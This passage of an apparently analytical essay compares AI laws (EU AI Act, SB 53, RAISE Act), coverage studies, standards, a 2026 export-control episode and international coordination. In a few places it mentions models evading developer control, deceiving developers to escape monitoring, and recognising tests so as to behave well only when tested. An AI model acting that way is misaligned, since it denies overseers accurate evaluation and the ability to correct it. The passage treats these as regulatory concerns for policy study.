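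The UK tried to avoid this problem when it founded AISI. The institute describes itself as "like a startup in the government", and its early leaders included people from OpenAI and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute's origins to a 2023 meeting between the then prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of three leading AI companies. This political backing and the chance to study rival companies' models before release, which no company can offer, gave recruits reasons to join beyond the salary.

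People also move from government to industry. The parliamentary letter about OpenAI and Hugging Face expressed concern that Matt Clifford, chair of ARIA and a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a global lobbying role. Banning such moves would protect governments from conflicts of interest, but a strict ban would also discourage experts who expect to return to industry from working for a government.

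The Commission's recruitment difficulties come partly from its own rules. It normally hires only EU citizens, which excludes most researchers at American and British AI companies, and temporary contracts do little to attract people with permanent jobs elsewhere. It can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, which avoids some of these limits, but it still needs permanent staff who can judge the quality of those evaluations.

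Stability also affects recruitment. An experienced researcher joining CAISSI in late 2026 would find a centre with no permanent director, no recent publications and an uncertain line of command. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) argues that any collective action on AI has to include rebuilding expertise. Rebuilding expertise takes longer than passing a budget, because people who have left do not return as soon as funding is restored.

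Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The Star that she was kept up at night by how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond. AI agents may widen that gap. According to Faisal, OpenAI valued the use of its research agents in September 2026 at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. A government body that matched OpenAI's salaries could still do much less research if it could not also afford the agents.

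## What laws and technical standards cover

A regulator can enforce only the rules it has, and researchers use coverage studies to look for risks that the rules omit. They list the risks, read a set of laws, policies or standards, and record in a grid whether each document addresses each risk, leaving a cell empty where it does not.

### What a coverage study finds

The newest study of this kind, *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), builds on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which sorts more than 1,000 documents, most of them American, from an archive at Georgetown University. It covers the map's 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or a vote, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored every document against 24 risks.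 A document got 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described measures in detail, usually in a paragraph or more.

The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of the 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| AI that fails or performs unreliably | 261 | 38% | 71 |
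| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 6% | 2 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Several AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Over the whole grid of 16,416 cells, 84% are blank, 11% record a brief mention and 5% record detailed measures.

The 84% figure is a poor measure of coverage gaps because most documents have no reason to discuss most risks. For example, one of the 684 documents is part of a bill on flood forecasting that suggests machine learning as a topic for research fellowships. It has no reason to address biological weapons, so it scores a blank for that risk. A coverage gap exists only if no rule deals with a risk, and by that test coverage is much better. At least one document describes detailed measures for 22 of the 24 risks. The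 exceptions are AI welfare and the loss of value of human work and creativity.

That count overstates what the law covers. The sample includes bills that Congress never passed, and a detailed bill that died in committee gets the same score as a law in force.

Hung and colleagues also compared the documents with the views of 272 experts, who had rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk on a scale from 1 to 5. The simpler of their two measures is

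divergence = (vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − share of the risk's documents that mention the sector

A sector that experts rate 5, and that appears in 20% of the documents about a risk, therefore scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Finance had the largest overall divergence. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 for 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30% of the documents in any group of risks mentioned it. (The second measure also takes account of how detailed the documents are, and it puts finance and health care at the top.)

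The archive generally leaves out laws that apply to everyone and do not mention AI, so this result doesn't show that American banks can use AI as they please. Banks and hospitals are among the most heavily regulated businesses in the country. The way the score is calculated also makes it positive for most pairs, since experts rated nearly every sector fairly vulnerable and no sector appears in every document. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the scores as a ranking of where to look next.

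One of their most striking examples may be the result of a labelling error. They report that only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. But their appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and of weapons and cyberattacks. If the model scored documents by those definitions, the 20% is the share of documents on weapons and cyberattacks that mention finance, which would be unsurprising.

The scoring has had little checking. According to CSET, the Georgetown centre that keeps the archive, the pilot compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The researchers warned in an earlier version of the map, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, that the model did not understand "governance failure" well enough for that category's results to be usable. In the new study, governance failure is the second most mentioned risk, with 267 documents. The scoring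 instructions now tell the model not to count a document just because it describes how an agency works. This may have fixed the problem, but a systematic check is still under way.

Even perfect coding would not measure enforcement. The top score goes to long, detailed text, so a page of procedures that carry no penalty scores higher than a single sentence that lets an official take a product off the market. The text of a law also doesn't show whether the responsible body has staff or has ever used its powers. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their sample leaves out state law. Omitting state law is serious because the only American statutes written specifically for developers of the most advanced models are state laws.

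### The binding rules compared

The EU, California and New York all identify advanced models by the number of computing operations used to train them.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Company threshold | None | Full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
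| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| In force | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
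| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require independent audits of large developers. The annual audits begin in 2028. Under the California and New York laws, by contrast, regulators mostly rely on what a company publishes or reports.

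The EU's threshold for computing operations used in training is a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's strictest rules for models but outside SB 53 altogether. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it. This flexibility matters because the amount of training is an imperfect guide to danger. For example, a developer can improve a finished model by running it longer on each problem, which doesn't increase the training total.

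The laws also differ in what they require companies to achieve. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how strict it is. A developer may loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Four leading companies have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and SB 53 would still let them do so, but they would have to do it publicly. The AI Act goes further because it requires developers to reduce the risks they find, and the Commission can decide that they haven't done enough. But it doesn't state how much risk is acceptable either. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, and the code has them propose their own limits.

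The maximum fines differ even more. Anthropic took in $1 million, the lower maximum, about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. The EU's maximum for a company of that size would be about $980 million. A company could treat the lower fine as a minor expense but would be unlikely to treat the higher one that way. It would still have other reasons to obey the law, since an investigation can damage its reputation and a broken promise may help people who sue it.

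### Checking the supposed blanks

Lists of gaps in the law often begin with models that a company uses only internally. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for "greater visibility into internal deployments," mandatory incident reporting and a power to investigate. The law already provides for some of this.

SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The company must also send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. The office has no right to inspect the company to check them. The summaries are also confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

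The EU text is less clear. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One of its recitals (the introductory passages that guide interpretation) says the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal uses that affect neither customers nor anyone's rights, but it also says the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant duties. If a company eventually sells a model in Europe, the Commission can ask about the model's earlier history. If the company never sells it, a lawyer could argue either way about whether the duties apply, and the EU couldn't use its power to take the model off the market because the model was never on it.

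Loss of control is also less neglected than its thin coverage in the 38 federal documents suggests. California's SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that a framework must address. The EU's code of practice requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

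Some gaps in coverage remain. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a Californian developer had an incident like AISI's July 2026 incident and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would probably not require a report. Aviation regulators use reports of such near misses to learn about dangers before a crash.

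*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, uses a much broader definition. Under it, an incident occurs whenever an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set, even if nobody is hurt. The ten practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but all are voluntary, so only the narrower definition is binding in the US.

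A more basic omission is harm from interactions between AI agents. The laws assign duties to the developer of each model, but two companies' agents could cause damage by competing or colluding even if each had passed its own tests. Signatories to the EU's code are asked to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, which partly addresses the problem, but no developer has a duty to examine what happens when its agents interact with thousands of agents from other companies. Job losses also fall outside these laws. SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident.

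California, New York and Illinois also have no procedure for stopping the release of a dangerous model. An earlier version of New York's bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. No federal law provides such a procedure either, though the US government took two models off the market in June 2026.

### The export control episode

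The dispute began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was remarkably good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a "voluntary framework" for government access to the most advanced models and explicitly stated that it created no licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal forum, argued that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing or new statute, and that the courts would block any attempt without plausible statutory backing.

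A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with certain safeguards lifted, to a limited group of users. On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, in the US or abroad, including its own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the administration knew this and wanted the models gone for everybody.

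The U.S. Commerce Department used export law to restrict Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It sent an "is informed" letter, which it uses to tell one company that a particular product now needs a licence, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Under export rules, giving a foreign citizen access to a controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the letter the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model.

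The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed uncovered only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could find without any bypass. But one official told Axios, as quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Since neither side published the evidence, outsiders can't tell who was right about the risk.

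On 26 June the government let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Its letter, obtained by Axios, also recorded Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The commerce secretary cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that a product reaches the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

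OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model broadly only after the administration approved this in July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes much the same view of the June order. The two think tanks seldom agree on technology policy, so their shared view is harder to dismiss as partisan.

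The episode shows that a government can stop a frontier model within hours even without an AI law. That speed is the best argument for the administration's action, because a dangerous flaw in a model with hundreds of millions of users could cause harm before a hearing took place. The Center for American Progress, a critic, concedes that the action may have been legitimate.

But a dedicated statute would normally state which models it covers, what evidence an official needs, how long an order lasts and how a company can appeal. Here a single department decided. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of its export bureau told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to. The voluntary framework was finished in August but remains unpublished, so companies cannot prepare to meet it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders do not know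 which models it covers or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. It regulates who receives a technology, so it can restrict a model that millions of people use, some of them foreign. It would not restrict a company that let only its American staff use a dangerous model on American soil, because the company would not be exporting anything.

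A typical coverage study would have missed all of this. The 2018 Act is a general law that Congress did not write for AI models, and the Georgetown archive does not collect that type of document. Coverage studies can therefore miss strong legal powers, and they can also show full coverage where enforcement is weak.

### What a technical standard requires

Laws on advanced AI tend to use broad words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and technical standards are supposed to make them precise. A standard is a document in which specialists agree on how to do, make or measure something. Most of the best-known standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which works on AI jointly with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. National standards bodies send experts to a committee, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the result. The committee circulates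 drafts, answers comments and puts the text to a vote of the national bodies. The text is approved if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years.

Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it. In the EU, companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to obey the law, so most companies treat following one as the easiest way to comply.

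ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the standard AI companies cite most often, and Anthropic is certified to it. It describes a management system in which an organisation plans its controls, carries them out, checks the results and corrects what went wrong. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, give named people responsibility, assess how its systems affect people, keep records and audit itself, and an annex lists controls it can choose from. But *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a proposed list of risks for auditors, points out that ISO/IEC 42001 requires an impact assessment without saying which risks to assess. On this account, a management standard requires an organisation to manage risk but does not govern the results of its tests.

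NIST's main guidance, the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, is voluntary. It groups the work of managing AI risk under the headings govern, map, measure and manage, and lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

None of the laws or standards described here sets a measurable safety limit for AI. Europe's Euro 6 standard sets one for cars: a petrol car may emit at most 60 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and a laboratory can test whether it does. An equivalent for AI might require that testers with a given level of skill and a given budget fail to extract instructions for making a pathogen in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts. Without such a limit, a developer that withholds a model if testers succeed once in 1,000 attempts could hold the same ISO certificate as one that withholds a model only if they succeed once in ten.

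Management standards still have some value. A company that has never assigned responsibility for a risk is unlikely to control it, and auditors can already check for failures like this. Such checks don't show whether certified companies cause less harm. In a report for NIST, *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, Lane (2026) sketched how one might find out whether AI standards achieve their goals. According to GovCIO's *NIST Report Urges Measurable Outcomes for AI Standards*, the report's starting point is that clear metrics are often lacking.

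### Why Europe's standards delayed its law

The EU ran into problems because its AI Act depended on standards that did not exist yet. The Act's longest list of duties applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or forms part of a medical device. Most of these systems are not advanced models in the sense used here, though developers may build them on top of such models. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

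In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these duties into harmonised standards by April 2025. Their joint committee missed the date. It had to cover many industries, find consensus among national delegations and write requirements for technology that was still changing. The two organisations shortened their voting procedure in October 2025, but the Eticas paper still referred to the committee's standards in the future tense in July 2026.

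Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Without standards, a company would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant and risk a fine if it guessed wrong. In November 2025 the Commission therefore proposed to start the duties only once the standards and other aids were available, with final dates in case they never arrived. Legislators disliked a movable start date and kept only the final dates. The resulting amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. It moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

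Late standards were one of several causes of the delay. Several member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties, and companies and some governments had been pressing for lighter rules to help European industry. But supporters' most practical argument for a delay was that the standards were missing, and people who wanted strict rules found this difficult to answer.

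The postponement doesn't affect the rules for general-purpose models, because they depend less on harmonised standards. The AI Act lets developers rely on the code of practice until such standards appear. Outside experts wrote the code in under a year, with companies and campaigners commenting on drafts. Standards committees take much longer, but a code carries less legal weight than a standard, and companies are free not to sign it.

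### Standards for testing advanced models

Standards for testing the most advanced models are at an even earlier stage. In the US, NIST's testing centre, CAISI, writes most of them. When NIST announced a draft on automated tests of language models in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." It took comments on the draft until March 2026. According to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*, an international network of government testing bodies has also published a list of key practices and a list of questions its members have not settled.

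*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft released in August, sets out a general method for designing evaluations. In November, NIST (2026) issued a draft vocabulary for attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, released on 24 November 2026, is the draft closest to the concerns about weapons. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027. SI stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies now use for AI. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it.

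Measuring uplift usually means running an experiment with people. Suppose that 100 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in making a weapon. Half can use only a search engine, and five of them succeed. The other half can also use an AI model, and 15 succeed. The success rate is 10% without the model and 30% with it, so the measured uplift is 20 percentage points. Because chance can strongly affect results in groups this small, the true uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points.

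The answer also depends on whom testers recruit, whether safeguards are on, and which comparison group they use, all of which a standard would have to settle. Experts may gain less from a model than novices do, or may be the only people able to use its best advice. The comparison group may matter most. If testers compare each new model with the one before it, every test can show only a small uplift while the total grows dangerously large. A fixed comparison, such as a search engine without AI, avoids this but becomes artificial once nearly everyone uses AI for research.

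Some people object that it is too early to set standards. A committee that takes three years will finish long after the models it studied have gone out of use. Once a regulator accepts a test, companies have a reason to train models to pass it, and those that have invested in the approved method will resist a better one. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a standard based on the tests of 2024, when this was less of a problem, might now certify models for behaving well when they think they are being tested. Standards would also favour large developers, since they can afford compliance specialists and start-ups can't.

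Companies already use immature methods, and each picks its own, which makes their safety results hard to compare. A standard can specify how to run and report a test without setting a passing score. For example, it might require a developer to state how many people took part, whether the safeguards were on and how uncertain the result is. Such requirements go out of date slowly. NIST also includes the year in the number of its document on attacks on AI systems and has replaced earlier editions, so it can correct a mistake without starting again.

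That reply is convincing for NIST's voluntary guidance but less so for harmonised standards, which take a long time to write and therefore to revise. A bad method is most likely to become entrenched where a standard names a particular test and gives legal protection to whoever passes it. Waiting also has drawbacks, as the high-risk duties showed.

Illinois will soon face the same difficulty. Its first audits are due in 2028, and auditors will need standards to apply. If NIST finalizes its uplift draft in 2027, auditors could check how a developer measured the danger of its models. Otherwise they will probably rely on the company's own framework and on management standards like ISO/IEC 42001, and a developer with lenient limits and orderly records could pass.

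## How far governments coordinate internationally

National AI rules achieve less if other governments do nothing similar. New York regulators cannot inspect a developer in Hangzhou, and if the US government withdraws a model, an equivalent may soon be available from China. Researchers can measure coordination by which governments take part, what they promise, whether the promises are binding, how much money and staff support them, and whether governments keep them. Participation is the easiest of these to measure but the least informative. Few declarations on AI contain promises specific enough to check whether governments kept them.

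### The UN's membership count

The best-known membership count comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by an advisory body to the UN secretary-general. It counted how many of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN system each country had joined. The seven were the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a G7 ministers' statement, the drafting group for a Council of Europe treaty, and the declarations from summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Draft slides published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, give the full distribution.

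| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

The average country had joined about one. Most of the 118 were in the global South, but nine were among the 60 leading AI nations.

This result is partly due to which initiatives the advisory body sampled. The seven countries that had joined all seven initiatives were the members of the G7: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US. No other country could have joined all seven, because one was open only to G7 members. The advisory body also left out two resolutions on AI that the UN General Assembly had adopted without a vote earlier that year, and if it had included them, every country would have counted as taking part in at least one initiative.

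The advisory body's count of participation in seven initiatives excludes countries that took part only through the EU, so it misses the strongest coordination that exists, in which 27 states share one AI law with large fines. It also gives every country equal weight, even though China's absence matters far more to the control of advanced AI than the absence of a hundred countries that build no such models. China had joined only two of the seven, the G20 principles and the Bletchley declaration. The count is good evidence of which countries were included when others discussed the rules, which was the advisory body's main concern.

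Since 2024, the UN has created two AI bodies in which all its members have a say, and the most recent AI summit declaration has about three times as many signatories as the first. But governments have also formed rival groups. China made AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Asked in November about an AI declaration that the US had reportedly signed with nine other countries, China's foreign ministry said that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles in AI or divide the field by ideology (界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026)). A new count would find far fewer countries that belong to no international AI initiative, but part of that drop would come from groups that exclude a rival.

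### Four summits

The summits began as a British project about the dangers of the most capable models and have since grown into large gatherings about AI in general.

| Summit | Subject of the joint text | Who signed | Leading AI powers that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | 27 countries and the EU | China |
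| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries | US, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spreading the benefits of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | None |

None of the AI summit declarations is binding. It is easier to get 90 signatures on a statement about the benefits of AI than on one about limits to it, and the declarations moved away from safety as the number of signatures rose. Host governments also dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title after Bletchley.

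A government's refusal to sign an international statement needs as much interpretation as a signature. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris statement, but a tally of refusals would not show that their reasons differed. Britain wanted more from the statement, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The United States objected to the project itself, and its vice-president, JD Vance, used his speech in Paris to warn against excessive regulation.

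Governments made two promises specific enough to check. They kept their Bletchley promise to back the *International AI Safety Report*. At Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals, in time for Paris, for the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi one contains any thresholds. Companies also promised at Seoul to set their own limits, and more than half of them at least published a framework.

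### Testing together

The institutes that test advanced AI models have had an international network since 2024. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members. In December 2025 the members changed the network's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice.

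The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the third, in 2025, members tested AI agents, with Singapore leading the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK leading the work on cyberattacks. The aim was to find out whether institutes running the same test in different languages and laboratories would get comparable results. This matters because a government cannot rely on another's findings until it knows how much they depend on the tester. Members did not use the exercises to decide whether any model was safe to release. The closest they came to that was in late 2024, when the American and British institutes, without the other members, jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

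The network has no common budget, and members pay for their own work. At its launch, they announced about $11 million for research on AI-generated media, slightly more than the American centre's annual budget. The centre's troubles in 2026 therefore weaken the network directly, since most of the companies whose models the members want to test are based in the US.

The nine other members also depend on American permission to test American models. The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two newest models made no exception for their citizens. A joint testing network is of limited use if one member can withdraw access to the models without consulting the rest.

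### The UN bodies and the European treaty

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the US and Paraguay against. No more than two members may come from the same country. The panel's mandate excludes military AI.

The UN scientific panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven subjects, from the progress of AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said that scientists cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

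Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, and both documents warn that waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late. Counting them as separate achievements overstates how much new science governments have obtained. The panel adds legitimacy, because governments in Africa or Latin America that had no part in the earlier report helped to appoint it and may find its conclusions harder to dismiss as the view of rich countries.

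The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva a few days later. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners had two days to discuss how to regulate AI, which was changing faster than the rules governing it (Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026)). The Dialogue cannot adopt binding rules. The founding resolution asked UN staff to support both bodies from existing resources, so both began with far less money than a national testing institute.

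The Framework Convention on AI is a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join the treaty. The US, the UK and the EU were among the first to sign, which signals only an intention to join. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members, and it had not reached that threshold by the end of 2025.

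Even full ratification would do little about the dangers of advanced AI. The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each country may decide whether to apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. The treaty excludes national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A conference of the parties will review how countries carry it out, but cannot fine them. The convention is legally binding but weak in content. At Bletchley, governments named the gravest risks but made no binding commitments.

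### The United States and China

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The US and China resumed contacts in 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

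The two official texts, quoted side by side in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the White House version refers to "super intelligence" while the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout. The White House told reporters that both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". A more serious problem, which Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

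In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a dialogue in Shenzhen would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

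Bessent said afterwards that Presidents Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. In a single interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". A single drone strike might require human involvement under the first wording but not the second. Neither version includes a way for one country to check the other's weapons.

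US-China rivalry continued that week. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the chip curbs were among the things that could undo the improvement in relations. At the Shenzhen gathering, Trump said the US opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

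### Many meetings, few functions

Listing what coordination would have to achieve is more revealing than listing meetings.

| Function | What existed at the end of 2026 | Filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | *International AI Safety Report*; UN panel | Yes |
| Joint testing | Exercises by the ten-member network | Partly; China is absent and access is voluntary |
| Common standards | ISO standards; the network's guidance | Partly; no agreed limits on risk |
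| Incident warning | US–China channel announced in September | Barely; no published rule on when to use it |
| Verification that states keep their promises | Nothing for advanced AI | No |
| Enforcement | EU law within the EU; nothing worldwide | No |

Governments have held four summits, a UN dialogue and a run of presidential meetings in about three years, yet the lower rows of the table have not begun to fill. This suggests that meetings do not reliably lead to coordination. Governments have filled the functions that require none of them to give anything up. Every country is free to ignore a shared report, whereas verification would mean letting foreigners examine data centres and models that governments regard as strategic assets.

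The EU's training-compute threshold differs from the one in California and New York, and all three set different deadlines for reporting incidents. All three governments wrote their rules during or after meetings where officials discussed common approaches.

Defenders of the summits can reply that coordination often starts this way, with shared science before binding limits. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed governments to research and cooperation but not to cuts in harmful chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, agreed two years later, did require cuts. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because scientists could measure the ozone layer and chemical companies could develop substitutes. There is no agreed measure of the danger from an AI model, and the US and China both regard leadership in AI as a source of power. Three years of meetings are too few to show that the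 method has failed, but the number of meetings is a poor guide to how much governments have agreed to do.

### The case for small and informal contacts

Some people think that membership counts and summit texts miss the most important coordination. Eight of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 belong to American or Chinese companies, so an understanding between those two governments could cover most frontier AI development but would barely change a count of 193 countries. Small groups can also share things that would be impossible to share in large ones. The joint American and British tests of 2024 required access to unreleased models and trust between two teams, which a summit of 60 countries could not have provided.

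Informal meetings have sometimes produced more specific ideas than official ones. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, agreed on a list of things AI systems should never do, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval. The list is more concrete than any summit declaration, partly because the scientists could agree to it without committing any government.

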